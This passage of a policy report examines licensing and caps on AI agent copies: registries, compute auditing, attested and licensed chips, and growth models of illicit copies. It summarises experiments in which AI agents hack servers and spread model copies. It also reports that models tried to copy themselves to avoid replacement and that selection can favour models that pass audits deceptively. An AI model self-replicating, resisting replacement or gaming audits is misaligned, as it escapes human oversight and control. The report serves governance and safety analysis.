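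That would give up a lot for a benefit nobody has demonstrated. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered American voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, so legislators are unlikely to agree to it soon. Limited promises, such as preserving weights or reviewing a suspension by a fixed date, would concede much less and leave humans able to switch systems off. They might influence some systems, but only those that have fairly stable goals and trust the people making the promise. They offer little to a system that expects to gain more by escaping.

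### Privacy and the registrar's power

AULA's public register would be "name-blind", so it would not reveal the people behind an agent or the terms of their contracts. A shop could confirm that an agent had authority to spend $500 without learning whose agent it was. That may protect privacy better than the common practice of giving an agent its owner's passwords.

The logs would contain the more sensitive information. AULA records each decision to allow, block or refer an agent's action, and only the parties concerned can see the record. For a company that uses agents throughout its business, these records would form a detailed history of its work. Police, opposing lawyers and thieves would all want access. Making agents' decisions readable in court, as Hoel and Aguirre propose, would expose still more. Some operators might prefer to run illicit copies for this reason alone, just as some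 Uruguayan cannabis users avoid a register that collects much less information.

The admission rule would also give the registrar great power. If most banks and cloud companies refused unregistered agents, the registrar could put a company out of business by refusing to register its agents. If the registrar revoked an entry by mistake, a hospital whose 5,000 agents all descended from that entry could lose all of them at once.

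Blycha and colleagues want the registrar to be independent of every company that builds or deploys AI, and to owe duties to a court or regulator. A government could run the register itself or accredit someone else to do it. The protocols are open, so a country could replace its registry software, but it would still depend on their "steward" to maintain the specifications and certify that products comply. The steward is currently Nooriam, the Australian company that developed the protocols. Nooriam would presumably benefit if governments adopted AULA, and the paper cites the company's submission to an Australian parliamentary committee in support of several proposals. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over as steward as adoption grows.

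Appeals would be an important safeguard against bad decisions, but they are slow. An agent that doubled its copies every hour could go from one copy to nearly 17 million within a day, so the registrar would sometimes have to suspend first and hear the appeal later. Suspending first is easier to justify if the suspension is reversible and the operator can get a hearing within days. Even a few days might be too long for the hospital, which would need staff who could work without the agents.

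## Auditing and capping the number of copies

AULA's register would list the copies that operators declare, but to enforce a cap, a government would also need to know about undeclared ones. An auditor could try to count weight files or running instances, or measure the computing power that the instances use.

### What can an auditor count?

Copies of a model's weight files are nearly impossible to count once the weights are public. A developer can log who opens the weights in its own data centres, but it can't track files that others have downloaded. A file on a disconnected disk uses no electricity and sends no signals, so an inspector would have to find the disk.

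Running instances are easier to detect but hard to define. One set of Kimi K3's weights fills the memory of about ten H200 chips and can serve many conversations at once, so an auditor could count it as one instance or hundreds. The number of conversations also changes from second to second, and the auditor would usually have to get it from the operator's own software.

Computing power is the most practical thing to count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and explains that the approach is attractive because large amounts of computing need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and chips perform a measurable number of operations. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Inspectors can count the chips in a building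 and read its electricity meter.

An auditor could then compare the computing power an operator uses with the number of instances it has registered. Suppose an operator has registered 100,000 instances, each of which needs about 10^13 operations a second. Together they should use about 10^18 operations a second. If the chips are performing 1.5 × 10^18, the operator has to explain the difference, which would be enough for another 50,000 instances. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method when they compare a plant's declared uranium with what they measure. The method depends on accurate measurements, since an error of 5 per cent in this example could hide 5,000 copies.

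Researchers have mostly designed these measurements to detect the training of new models. Ansari cites software that recognises training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Copying a model involves no training, and a cap on copies would require governing the computing used to run models. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for doing this.

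The auditor also has to know where the chips are. One method is to time a chip's reply to a coded message from a server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to track the chips' location or monitor inventories. The semiconductor industry's trade association called such requirements potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could track its chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip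 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed in early December. Nvidia has also said it will require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its chips. These measures are meant to catch smuggling, and a chip's location does not show how many copies of a model it is running.

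### Licence servers and protected chips

Software companies have capped how many people can use a program at once for decades. An engineering firm might buy 50 licences for a design program and install a licence server on its network. The program requests a licence from the server when an employee opens it and returns the licence when the employee closes it. If all 50 licences are in use, the server refuses further requests. If a computer crashes, the server detects that it has stopped responding and makes its licence available again.

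An AI provider could count instances in the same way without buying new chips. But the check would be in the software that runs the model, so anyone who had the weights could run them with other software that didn't include it.

Encryption could close that gap for models whose weights are still secret. The developer would distribute the weights in encrypted form, and they would be usable only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip would first have to prove what it was running, a process called remote attestation:

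1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes the information that others need to check the chip's signature.
2. When an operator starts the model, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software in its protected area.
3. The developer's server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
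4. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software and confirms that the operator is below its limit.
5. The server sends the key to the weights, and the chip decrypts them inside the protected area.

Much of the hardware for this exists. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area and can sign such statements, mainly so that cloud customers can keep their data private. Google uses similar features to verify the chips in its own data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

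Hardware limits on copies of a large model are still mostly at the design stage. Ansari reported in April 2026 that protection on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover work spread across several of them, so it could not have covered a model that needs ten chips. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support this. Many other protected areas are on ordinary processors, and in tests of DeepSeek models that Gomes cites, graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast. Gomes concludes that the approach already works for smaller models. It cannot limit copies of a model whose unencrypted weights are already public.

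### Allowing one running instance

A protected area does not by itself prevent duplication. *No Forking Way* (2023) notes that SGX, Intel's version, cannot distinguish two copies of the same program on one machine. If a server sends a secret to one copy, the other can get it too. *SinClave* (2023) proposes giving each copy a unique page of data before it starts, which changes its fingerprint. The server releases its secrets only after confirming that the instance is unique.

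Moving a program between machines can also duplicate it, because for a time both machines have it. Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*, built a system called TALOS to prevent this. Each machine keeps a table of its active protected programs and refuses to start one that is already active. When a second machine requests a program, the first checks the request, pauses the program and sends its encrypted working data. The second machine starts the program and returns evidence that it has resumed correctly. The first machine shuts down the original only after receiving this evidence, and both then update their tables. If the evidence is wrong, the first machine cancels the move.

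The researchers tested TALOS on Intel processors and an open-source processor design, but not on AI chips or with AI models. TALOS also relies on every machine running the approved software, which a central authority checks when the machine joins the network.

AI agents would be harder to move than the programs in such experiments. Gomes cites another prototype, Keyfort, that can move a protected program with up to 16 kilobytes of working data in 0.7 seconds. The working data for a long conversation with a large model can take up several gigabytes.

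Gomes wants to use these techniques to stop unauthorised copying of the most capable models. He would tie each running instance to an approved deployment on attested hardware. He calls this "single-instance semantics", but presumably an operator with 500 approvals could run 500 instances. The rule would work like a licence server that the operator could not bypass by changing its software.

A limit of one copy would need an exception for spares. A hospital might keep a second instance ready in case a machine failed, and a strict limit would leave it without a replacement. A regulator could allow a paused spare, but would then have to verify that it stayed paused.

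### Chips that need a licence

Another approach is to license the chip, whatever model it runs. In the design by Aarne and colleagues, each data-centre chip would contain a security module that stopped it from running without up-to-date software and a valid licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically and could refuse if the owner had broken the rules. Ansari describes a gentler version from a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1 per cent of its normal speed.

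A licence can also run out after a set amount of computation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each chip has a budget of operations and stops or slows down when it has used it up. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a signed licence that names a model, a budget and a period of validity. The chip would check its use against the licence every time the model ran, without a network connection.

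The proposals differ on where to put the licence check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would use a separate processor, which Ansari describes as sharing a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Regulators could require a licence for any use of the chip or only for risky work, such as very large training runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip. Ansari calculates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. A separate enclosure is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

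As of 2026, these are still designs, although some of the parts exist. The H100 counts the operations it performs, but its counters are meant for finding faults and have little protection against tampering. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototype of the on-chip mechanisms needed to regulate AI.

Chip security would also have to improve, because current protections are not designed to withstand a well-equipped owner with physical access. Ansari argues that perfect protection is unnecessary. It may be enough to make cheating cost more than a licence for most owners and to ensure that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find.

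The designs will take years to put into practice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, set a 2027 target for deployment. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that were secure enough, and Ansari added four years for the chips to become widespread. If firms started in January 2027, licensed chips would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035.

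### The nanotechnology precedent

The idea of making replication depend on outside permission is older than AI chips. In the 1980s and 1990s, some scientists worried that microscopic machines able to build copies of themselves might multiply out of control. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which such machines would carry no complete instructions. A central computer would transmit the instructions, and the machines would stop if the transmission stopped.

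The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, included this idea in voluntary guidelines that it first drafted in 1999. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The institute's suggested safeguards included built-in termination dates and making replicators depend on broadcast instructions and on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature.

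A chip licence that expires is a similar safeguard, since copies stop running unless someone outside renews it. The designer of a nanotechnological replicator could build this dependence into the machine itself, but an ordinary file of weights doesn't contain it. The hardware would have to supply it, and the file would still run on any suitable hardware that doesn't require a licence.

The guidelines have never had a real test, because nobody has built the general-purpose replicators they were written for. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, who had done much to popularise the original fear, argued that nanotechnology could manufacture goods without free-standing replicators. AI developers can't avoid copying as easily, because they serve more customers by running more instances.

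### Turning computing power into a cap

If computing power is the easiest thing to measure, a regulator could limit copies by limiting computing. It would have to convert one into the other. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and as a rule of thumb it performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. This gives a formula:

maximum instances = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × weights used per token × tokens per second)

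Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 20 per cent of that in practice. It has 2 × 10^18 usable operations a second. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, with two operations per weight, and an instance produces 50 tokens a second, the instance needs 10^13 operations a second. The data centre can therefore run at most 200,000 instances, or fewer if it lacks enough memory.

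The limit changes greatly with the model:

| Model | Tokens per second | Maximum instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion weights | 50 | 200,000 |
| 10 billion weights | 50 | 2 million |
| 10 billion weights, compressed | 50 | 4 million |
| 10 billion weights, compressed | 5 | 40 million |

Compression here means storing each weight with half as many bits, which can roughly double the speed of chips that support the smaller format. An operator could also run more instances by running each one more slowly (last row).

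A regulator that wanted no more than 200,000 instances of any model at 50 tokens a second would have to base the limit on the small compressed model. That would cut the data centre's computing power to a twentieth, enough for only 10,000 instances of the large model. The regulator could instead set a separate limit for each model, but the auditor would then have to know which model was running, so operators would need attestation or something similar to prove it.

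The conversion from computing power to number of copies also goes out of date. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30 per cent a year, so much of the drop presumably came from smaller and more efficient models. A computing limit that allowed 1,000 copies at a given level of ability in one year might allow many times that number two years later.

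A regulator could limit computing power instead of the number of copies. For ordinary harms such as spam or fraud, the total work that copies can do may matter more than how many there are. The number matters more if the fear is that a system will survive in places nobody knows about, because even a slow copy of a small model could preserve it.

### Older chips and home computers

Licensing new chips would not control the chips that people already own, but Gomes argues that these would make up a shrinking share of computing power as new chips entered use. He compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals over several years. If every new chip needed a licence and total computing power doubled each year, existing chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years.

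The share of old chips would fall, but they might still run more illicit copies than before. An old chip can run more copies as models become more efficient, whereas technical progress does not make an old refrigerator leak more. If the computing needed per copy halved every year, chips that could run 1,000 illicit copies today could run 8,000 in three years. A tight cap would also give operators a reason to keep old chips or buy smuggled ones, much as the Dutch deposit limits may have pushed some gamblers to illegal sites.

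Home computers are another gap. Aarne and colleagues would license mainly data-centre chips, and would consider limited controls on consumer chips only if governments restricted their export. Ansari cites a warning that computing limits strict enough to catch small models would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business. Exempting home computers therefore seems sensible, especially since one home computer cannot run many copies of a capable model, but 100,000 of them running one copy each would leave 100,000 copies outside the cap.

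Gomes points out that machines without an internet connection can still be licensed, because a chip can check a licence offline and someone can deliver the renewal by hand. He would also require regular check-ins, and missing one would reduce a machine's capability instead of shutting it down immediately. That would keep a factory or military base from losing its systems because of a late delivery, but it would also let an illicit operator keep running for longer.

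### Surveillance and control of the licences

Aarne and colleagues argue that a chip can prove a specific claim to a regulator, such as how many operations it has performed, without revealing the data it processed. An auditor could therefore enforce a cap without reading anyone's conversations, which addresses the possible objection that such a chip is a surveillance device.

Even limited reports can be sensitive. A daily count of operations would reveal whether a company's business was growing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that its licence checks would require a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which could worry the owners of isolated data centres, who want no data to leave. Ansari concludes that stronger privacy always weakens verification to some degree.

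The greater danger may be the power of whoever issues the licences. *Resourced Authority* gives that power to whoever holds the key that signs them. A government with the key could shut down a rival country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences. The United States would be the obvious candidate to hold it because its companies design most of the advanced chips, but other countries would be unlikely to accept this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of AI inspections often cite as a model, has no power to switch off a member's reactors.

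*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests relying mainly on general rules that every chip applies in the same way, which is a partial answer. A rule that binds everyone is hard to use against one company. But a licence is useful because a regulator has the discretion to withhold it from a particular operator, for example one that has lied about its copies in a way the chips cannot detect.

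Several governments could share the signing key so that no country could act alone, but this protection would depend heavily on the voting rule. If renewal needed unanimous consent, any one member could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A majority rule would prevent this, but a bloc could still cut off a minority. Licences could instead renew automatically unless a majority objected, which would make abuse harder but leave an illicit operator running while the members argued. Ansari found that nobody had yet put a detailed design for such shared control into practice.

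## Self-copying experiments and the growth of an unlicensed population

AI copies able to set up further copies could multiply on their own, unlike heroin or pirated songs, so their numbers could grow while governments were still deciding whether to suspend a licence. The number of illicit copies at the start of a licensing scheme would then matter less than how fast they multiplied and how fast the authorities removed them.

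### Tests up to mid-2026

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models on RepliBench, a suite of 86 tasks covering these skills. The models could do many parts of the process, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

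Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, has since tested whether an agent can break into a server, copy a model there and get the copy to answer requests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs of this full sequence. In an earlier experiment at Fudan University, a model copied itself in 70 per cent of trials, but the researchers had given it direct access to the destination machine.

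Palisade's open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model instead. Their results measure skill at copying a model and are not strictly self-replication. These are the results for the first server:

| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
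|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Anyone with the Qwen weights can train away the refusals, so for those models the first column better shows what a determined person could do.

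The test conditions made copying easy. Air and colleagues told the agents what to do and which server to attack. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences, a password stored where an intruder could find it, and chips powerful enough to run the model. The researchers think finding such servers on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring.

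In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model received a single instruction on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. Such chains were unreliable. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first server to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The servers had different flaws, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the copies became less capable.

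The number of copies can grow even when most attempts fail. If one attempt in 17 succeeds, a copy that makes more than 17 attempts before anyone removes it will, on average, produce more than one new copy. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy would probably run out of suitable servers before it ran out of time.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an AI system spread for longer. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and theirs used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each one. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. It reached an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent, and the longest chains of copying ran to seven generations. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

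Most of those 20 machines did not hold a copy of the model's weights. Only five of the 33 were meant to be able to run the model, and the rest ran the worm's control software and sent their queries elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers ran all queries on a shared pool of chips. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Anthropic's household devices

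Both groups worked with expensive AI chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether self-copying could work without them. The two Anthropic researchers linked 15 cheap Android television boxes, which together ran one model with 26 billion weights. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 100-word answer would take about six minutes. 林 (2026), in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, points out that this part of the study involved no self-copying, because the researchers bought, connected and configured the boxes themselves.

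The copying test used eight isolated cloud machines that imitated Android devices. A large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, directed the process. It got a working model onto all eight machines in four of five trials and onto seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Three smaller models set up no working copies.

The test conditions were much simpler than those in the real world. The imitation devices accepted commands without a login, and KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* notes that the tests left out some security steps. GLM-5.2 also stayed on an outside server throughout and installed a different, much smaller model with 8 billion weights. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the copying. The trials showed that an AI system can spread working copies of a model, but not that those copies could continue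 on their own.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether later attempts could benefit from earlier ones. A model with 9 billion weights tried to get a second model running on unfamiliar hardware. When it got stuck, a fresh instance took over, using notes earlier instances had written about their failures. 华尔街见闻 reports that the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, without any retraining. Letting the small model consult a much stronger one made no difference, apparently because it could not come up with useful questions.

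If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026. They use a general index of AI ability as a stand-in for skill at copying. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's more cautious view that the experiment revealed significant challenges in building such a replicator.

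### Has it happened outside a test?

None of these studies documents a self-sustaining population of AI copies outside a test, and there appears to be no public report of one as of early December 2026. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did leave its test environment, but that break-in isn't an example of such a population.

Models also show little sign of trying to replicate without a reason. Air and colleagues cite the AI Security Institute's finding that models made no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although their success rate on replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. In other experiments, some models tried to copy themselves after learning that their developers would replace them.

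Anthropic and OpenAI now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules than they once did. Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

The more immediate danger is probably that someone will release self-copying software on purpose. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals than about AI systems acting alone. Criminals would find many poorly protected devices to infect. Kimwolf, an ordinary piece of malware, infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly television boxes and routers.

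If AI copies took over a network of that size and each used 15 devices, there would be about 133,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman calculated that their combined computing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a tiny fraction of a large data centre's power, but it would be enough to keep a model in existence.

### How soon could illicit copies catch up?

Suppose that licensed copies grow at rate *a*, illicit copies multiply at rate *b*, and enforcement removes illicit copies at rate *r*. If L is the number of licensed copies and I the number of illicit ones, then:

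growth of L = a × L

growth of I = (b − r) × I

The ratio of illicit to licensed copies changes at the rate b − r − a, because the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator. If this rate stays positive, illicit copies will eventually outnumber licensed ones, however few there were at the start.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 illicit copies and 1,000,000 licensed ones. After removals, the illicit population grows by 20 per cent a month and the licensed one by 2 per cent. The ratio of illicit to licensed copies is therefore multiplied each month by 1.20 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.176. It has to rise a thousandfold for the two populations to be equal, which takes about 42 months. Each population then has roughly 2.3 million copies.

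| Change to the example | Months to parity |
|---|---|
| None | About 42 |
| A cap stops all growth in licensed copies | 38 |
| 90% of illicit copies switch to the licensed channel at the start | 57 |
| Illicit growth falls from 20% to 10% a month | 91 |
| Illicit copies decline | Never |

The cap brings parity forward, although it adds no illicit copies. It raises the illicit share simply by holding the licensed population down.

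A mass switch to the licensed channel would have a limited effect. Even if 90 per cent of 1,000 illicit copies became licensed on the first day, the remaining 100 would grow back to 1,000 in only 13 months. The evidence from cannabis and streaming is mostly about this kind of switching. It provides little information about the growth rate, which matters much more if illicit copies can reproduce.

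### When the hardware runs out

No population can grow by 20 per cent a month for ever. In the network that Guan and colleagues built, the number of machines reached rose roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. Linear growth would be far less threatening. If the 1,000 illicit copies in the example increased by 200 a month instead of 20 per cent, there would be only 9,400 after 42 months.

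A standard way to allow for limited hardware is to assume that illicit copies can use at most K machines and that copying slows as these fill up:

growth of I = b × I × (1 − I/K) − r × I

If the copying rate b is greater than the removal rate r, the number of illicit copies settles at K × (1 − r/b), where K is the number of usable machines. With 50,000 usable machines, a copying rate of 30 per cent a month and a removal rate of 10 per cent, it settles at about 33,000. Illicit copies would then never outnumber a million licensed ones.

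Doubling the removal rate to 20 per cent would halve the illicit population to about 17,000, but it would persist and could recover after any raid that missed a few copies. It would also grow again if people bought more devices or if smaller models became capable enough to run on them. To eliminate the population, enforcement has to remove copies faster than they can multiply even when hardware is plentiful. Even then, at a removal rate of 40 per cent a month, the population would take nearly eight years to fall from 33,000 copies to one.

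To stop the population from growing, defenders have to remove half of the copies in less time than the copies take to double. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices. If it were five days, ordinary corporate security would be too slow, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days just to detect an intrusion.

林 describes a trial with more hopeful results. It involved 220 customers of an internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai, an older worm that attacks household electronics. The provider restricted the customers' connections and told them how to clean up, and 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, equivalent to removing half of the remaining infections about every four days. Email alone had no visible effect. However, Mirai could not adapt to its surroundings as an AI worm might, and the provider already knew which customers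 to contact.

### What a licence would have to do

A cap on licensed copies does not by itself make illicit copies multiply more slowly or disappear faster. To do that, a licensing scheme would also have to deny illicit copies computing power, money or public tolerance.

Licensed chips could keep large models off illicit hardware, but television boxes would be outside any such system. The best defence there may be better device security. Britain, for example, has banned weak default passwords on connected products. Internet providers could also look for household devices that suddenly start sending files of several gigabytes, since even compressed weights are large.

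Cutting off income works best against human operators. The admission rule, which shuts unregistered agents out of ordinary business, would reduce these operators' profits but would hardly slow a copy that spreads through hijacked devices.

Licensing could either reduce or increase tolerance of illicit copies. If people can easily get a lawful copy, they may have less sympathy for those who run illicit ones and be more willing to report them. But Air and colleagues point out that the AI industry already moves large models between machines routinely, which makes a suspicious transfer harder to notice. This problem will get worse as copying becomes more ordinary.

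A cap is more useful if licensed copies leak. Suppose the illicit population would shrink by 5 per cent a month without leaks, but one licensed copy in 10,000 leaks into illicit use each month. A million licensed copies would then add 100 illicit ones a month, and the illicit population would settle at 2,000, where the monthly decline offsets the leaks. Halving the number of licensed copies would halve the illicit population, but so would halving the leakage rate through better security, which would not limit lawful use.

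### Breeding for compliance

The growth and removal rates may also change because some kinds of copy spread better than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that deceive people or seek power, where those traits help them spread.

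Exact copies of a file do not vary, so natural selection cannot act on them. Recent experiments suggest two possible sources of variation. Anthropic's model passed on notes that made later instances more successful, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built could alter its own code after taking over a machine. To demonstrate natural selection, researchers would still have to show that copies with better notes or altered code left more descendants.

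A licence would influence which systems multiply, much as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing those that were calmest around people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 18 per cent of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. Similarly, if developers were allowed to make a million copies only of models that obey the rules, they would have a strong reason to build obedient models.

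But selection favors systems that pass the test, even if they lack the trait the regulator wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with tiny self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he measured every new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent.

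Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved not to copy at all when given the test inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, and programs evolved that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random, which gave them a fair chance of passing. Selection alone produced these behaviors, since the programs were far too simple to intend any deception.

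The same could happen with a copying licence. Suppose that developers submit 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of which would break the rules in ordinary use. An audit catches 80 of those and approves the remaining 920. The 20 bad versions that get through are only about 2 per cent of those approved, but they are good at passing audits. If every version starts with the same number of copies, and the bad ones grow by 10 per cent a month because they are more profitable while the rest grow by 5 per cent, copies of the bad versions would outnumber the others in just under seven years. Unannounced checks on copies in everyday use would help, because a system would find it harder to tell when it was being tested.

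Enforcement has a similar effect on illicit copies. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and defenders would probably catch one like it early. Copies that spread slowly or occupy neglected devices would survive longer, so the removal rate could fall over time even if the authorities tried just as hard. Licensing might strengthen this effect by drawing the operators with the least to hide out of the unlicensed population.

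### Limits on digital reproduction

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider AI systems whose interests might count morally. They observe that human populations take decades to double, whereas digital minds could double as fast as the available hardware allowed. A guaranteed income for every mind would soon become unworkable unless society limited reproduction or changed what each new mind was entitled to. For example, a hypothetical $10 billion fund could give a million minds $10,000 each, but after ten doublings of the population it could give them less than $10 each.

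Limits on copying could protect the copies as well as humans, because unlimited copying might drive each copy's income down to the cost of running it. But the limits would have to bind everyone, since those who refused to limit their copying would multiply fastest. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that only a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could reliably control where evolution leads.

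Governments are unlikely to create such an authority to license AI copies, but they may not need to agree on everything. Two countries could set different caps on licensed copies without much danger to each other, but a country that tolerated self-spreading illicit copies could keep reinfecting its neighbours. An agreement to remove those copies would therefore be more urgent than a common cap.
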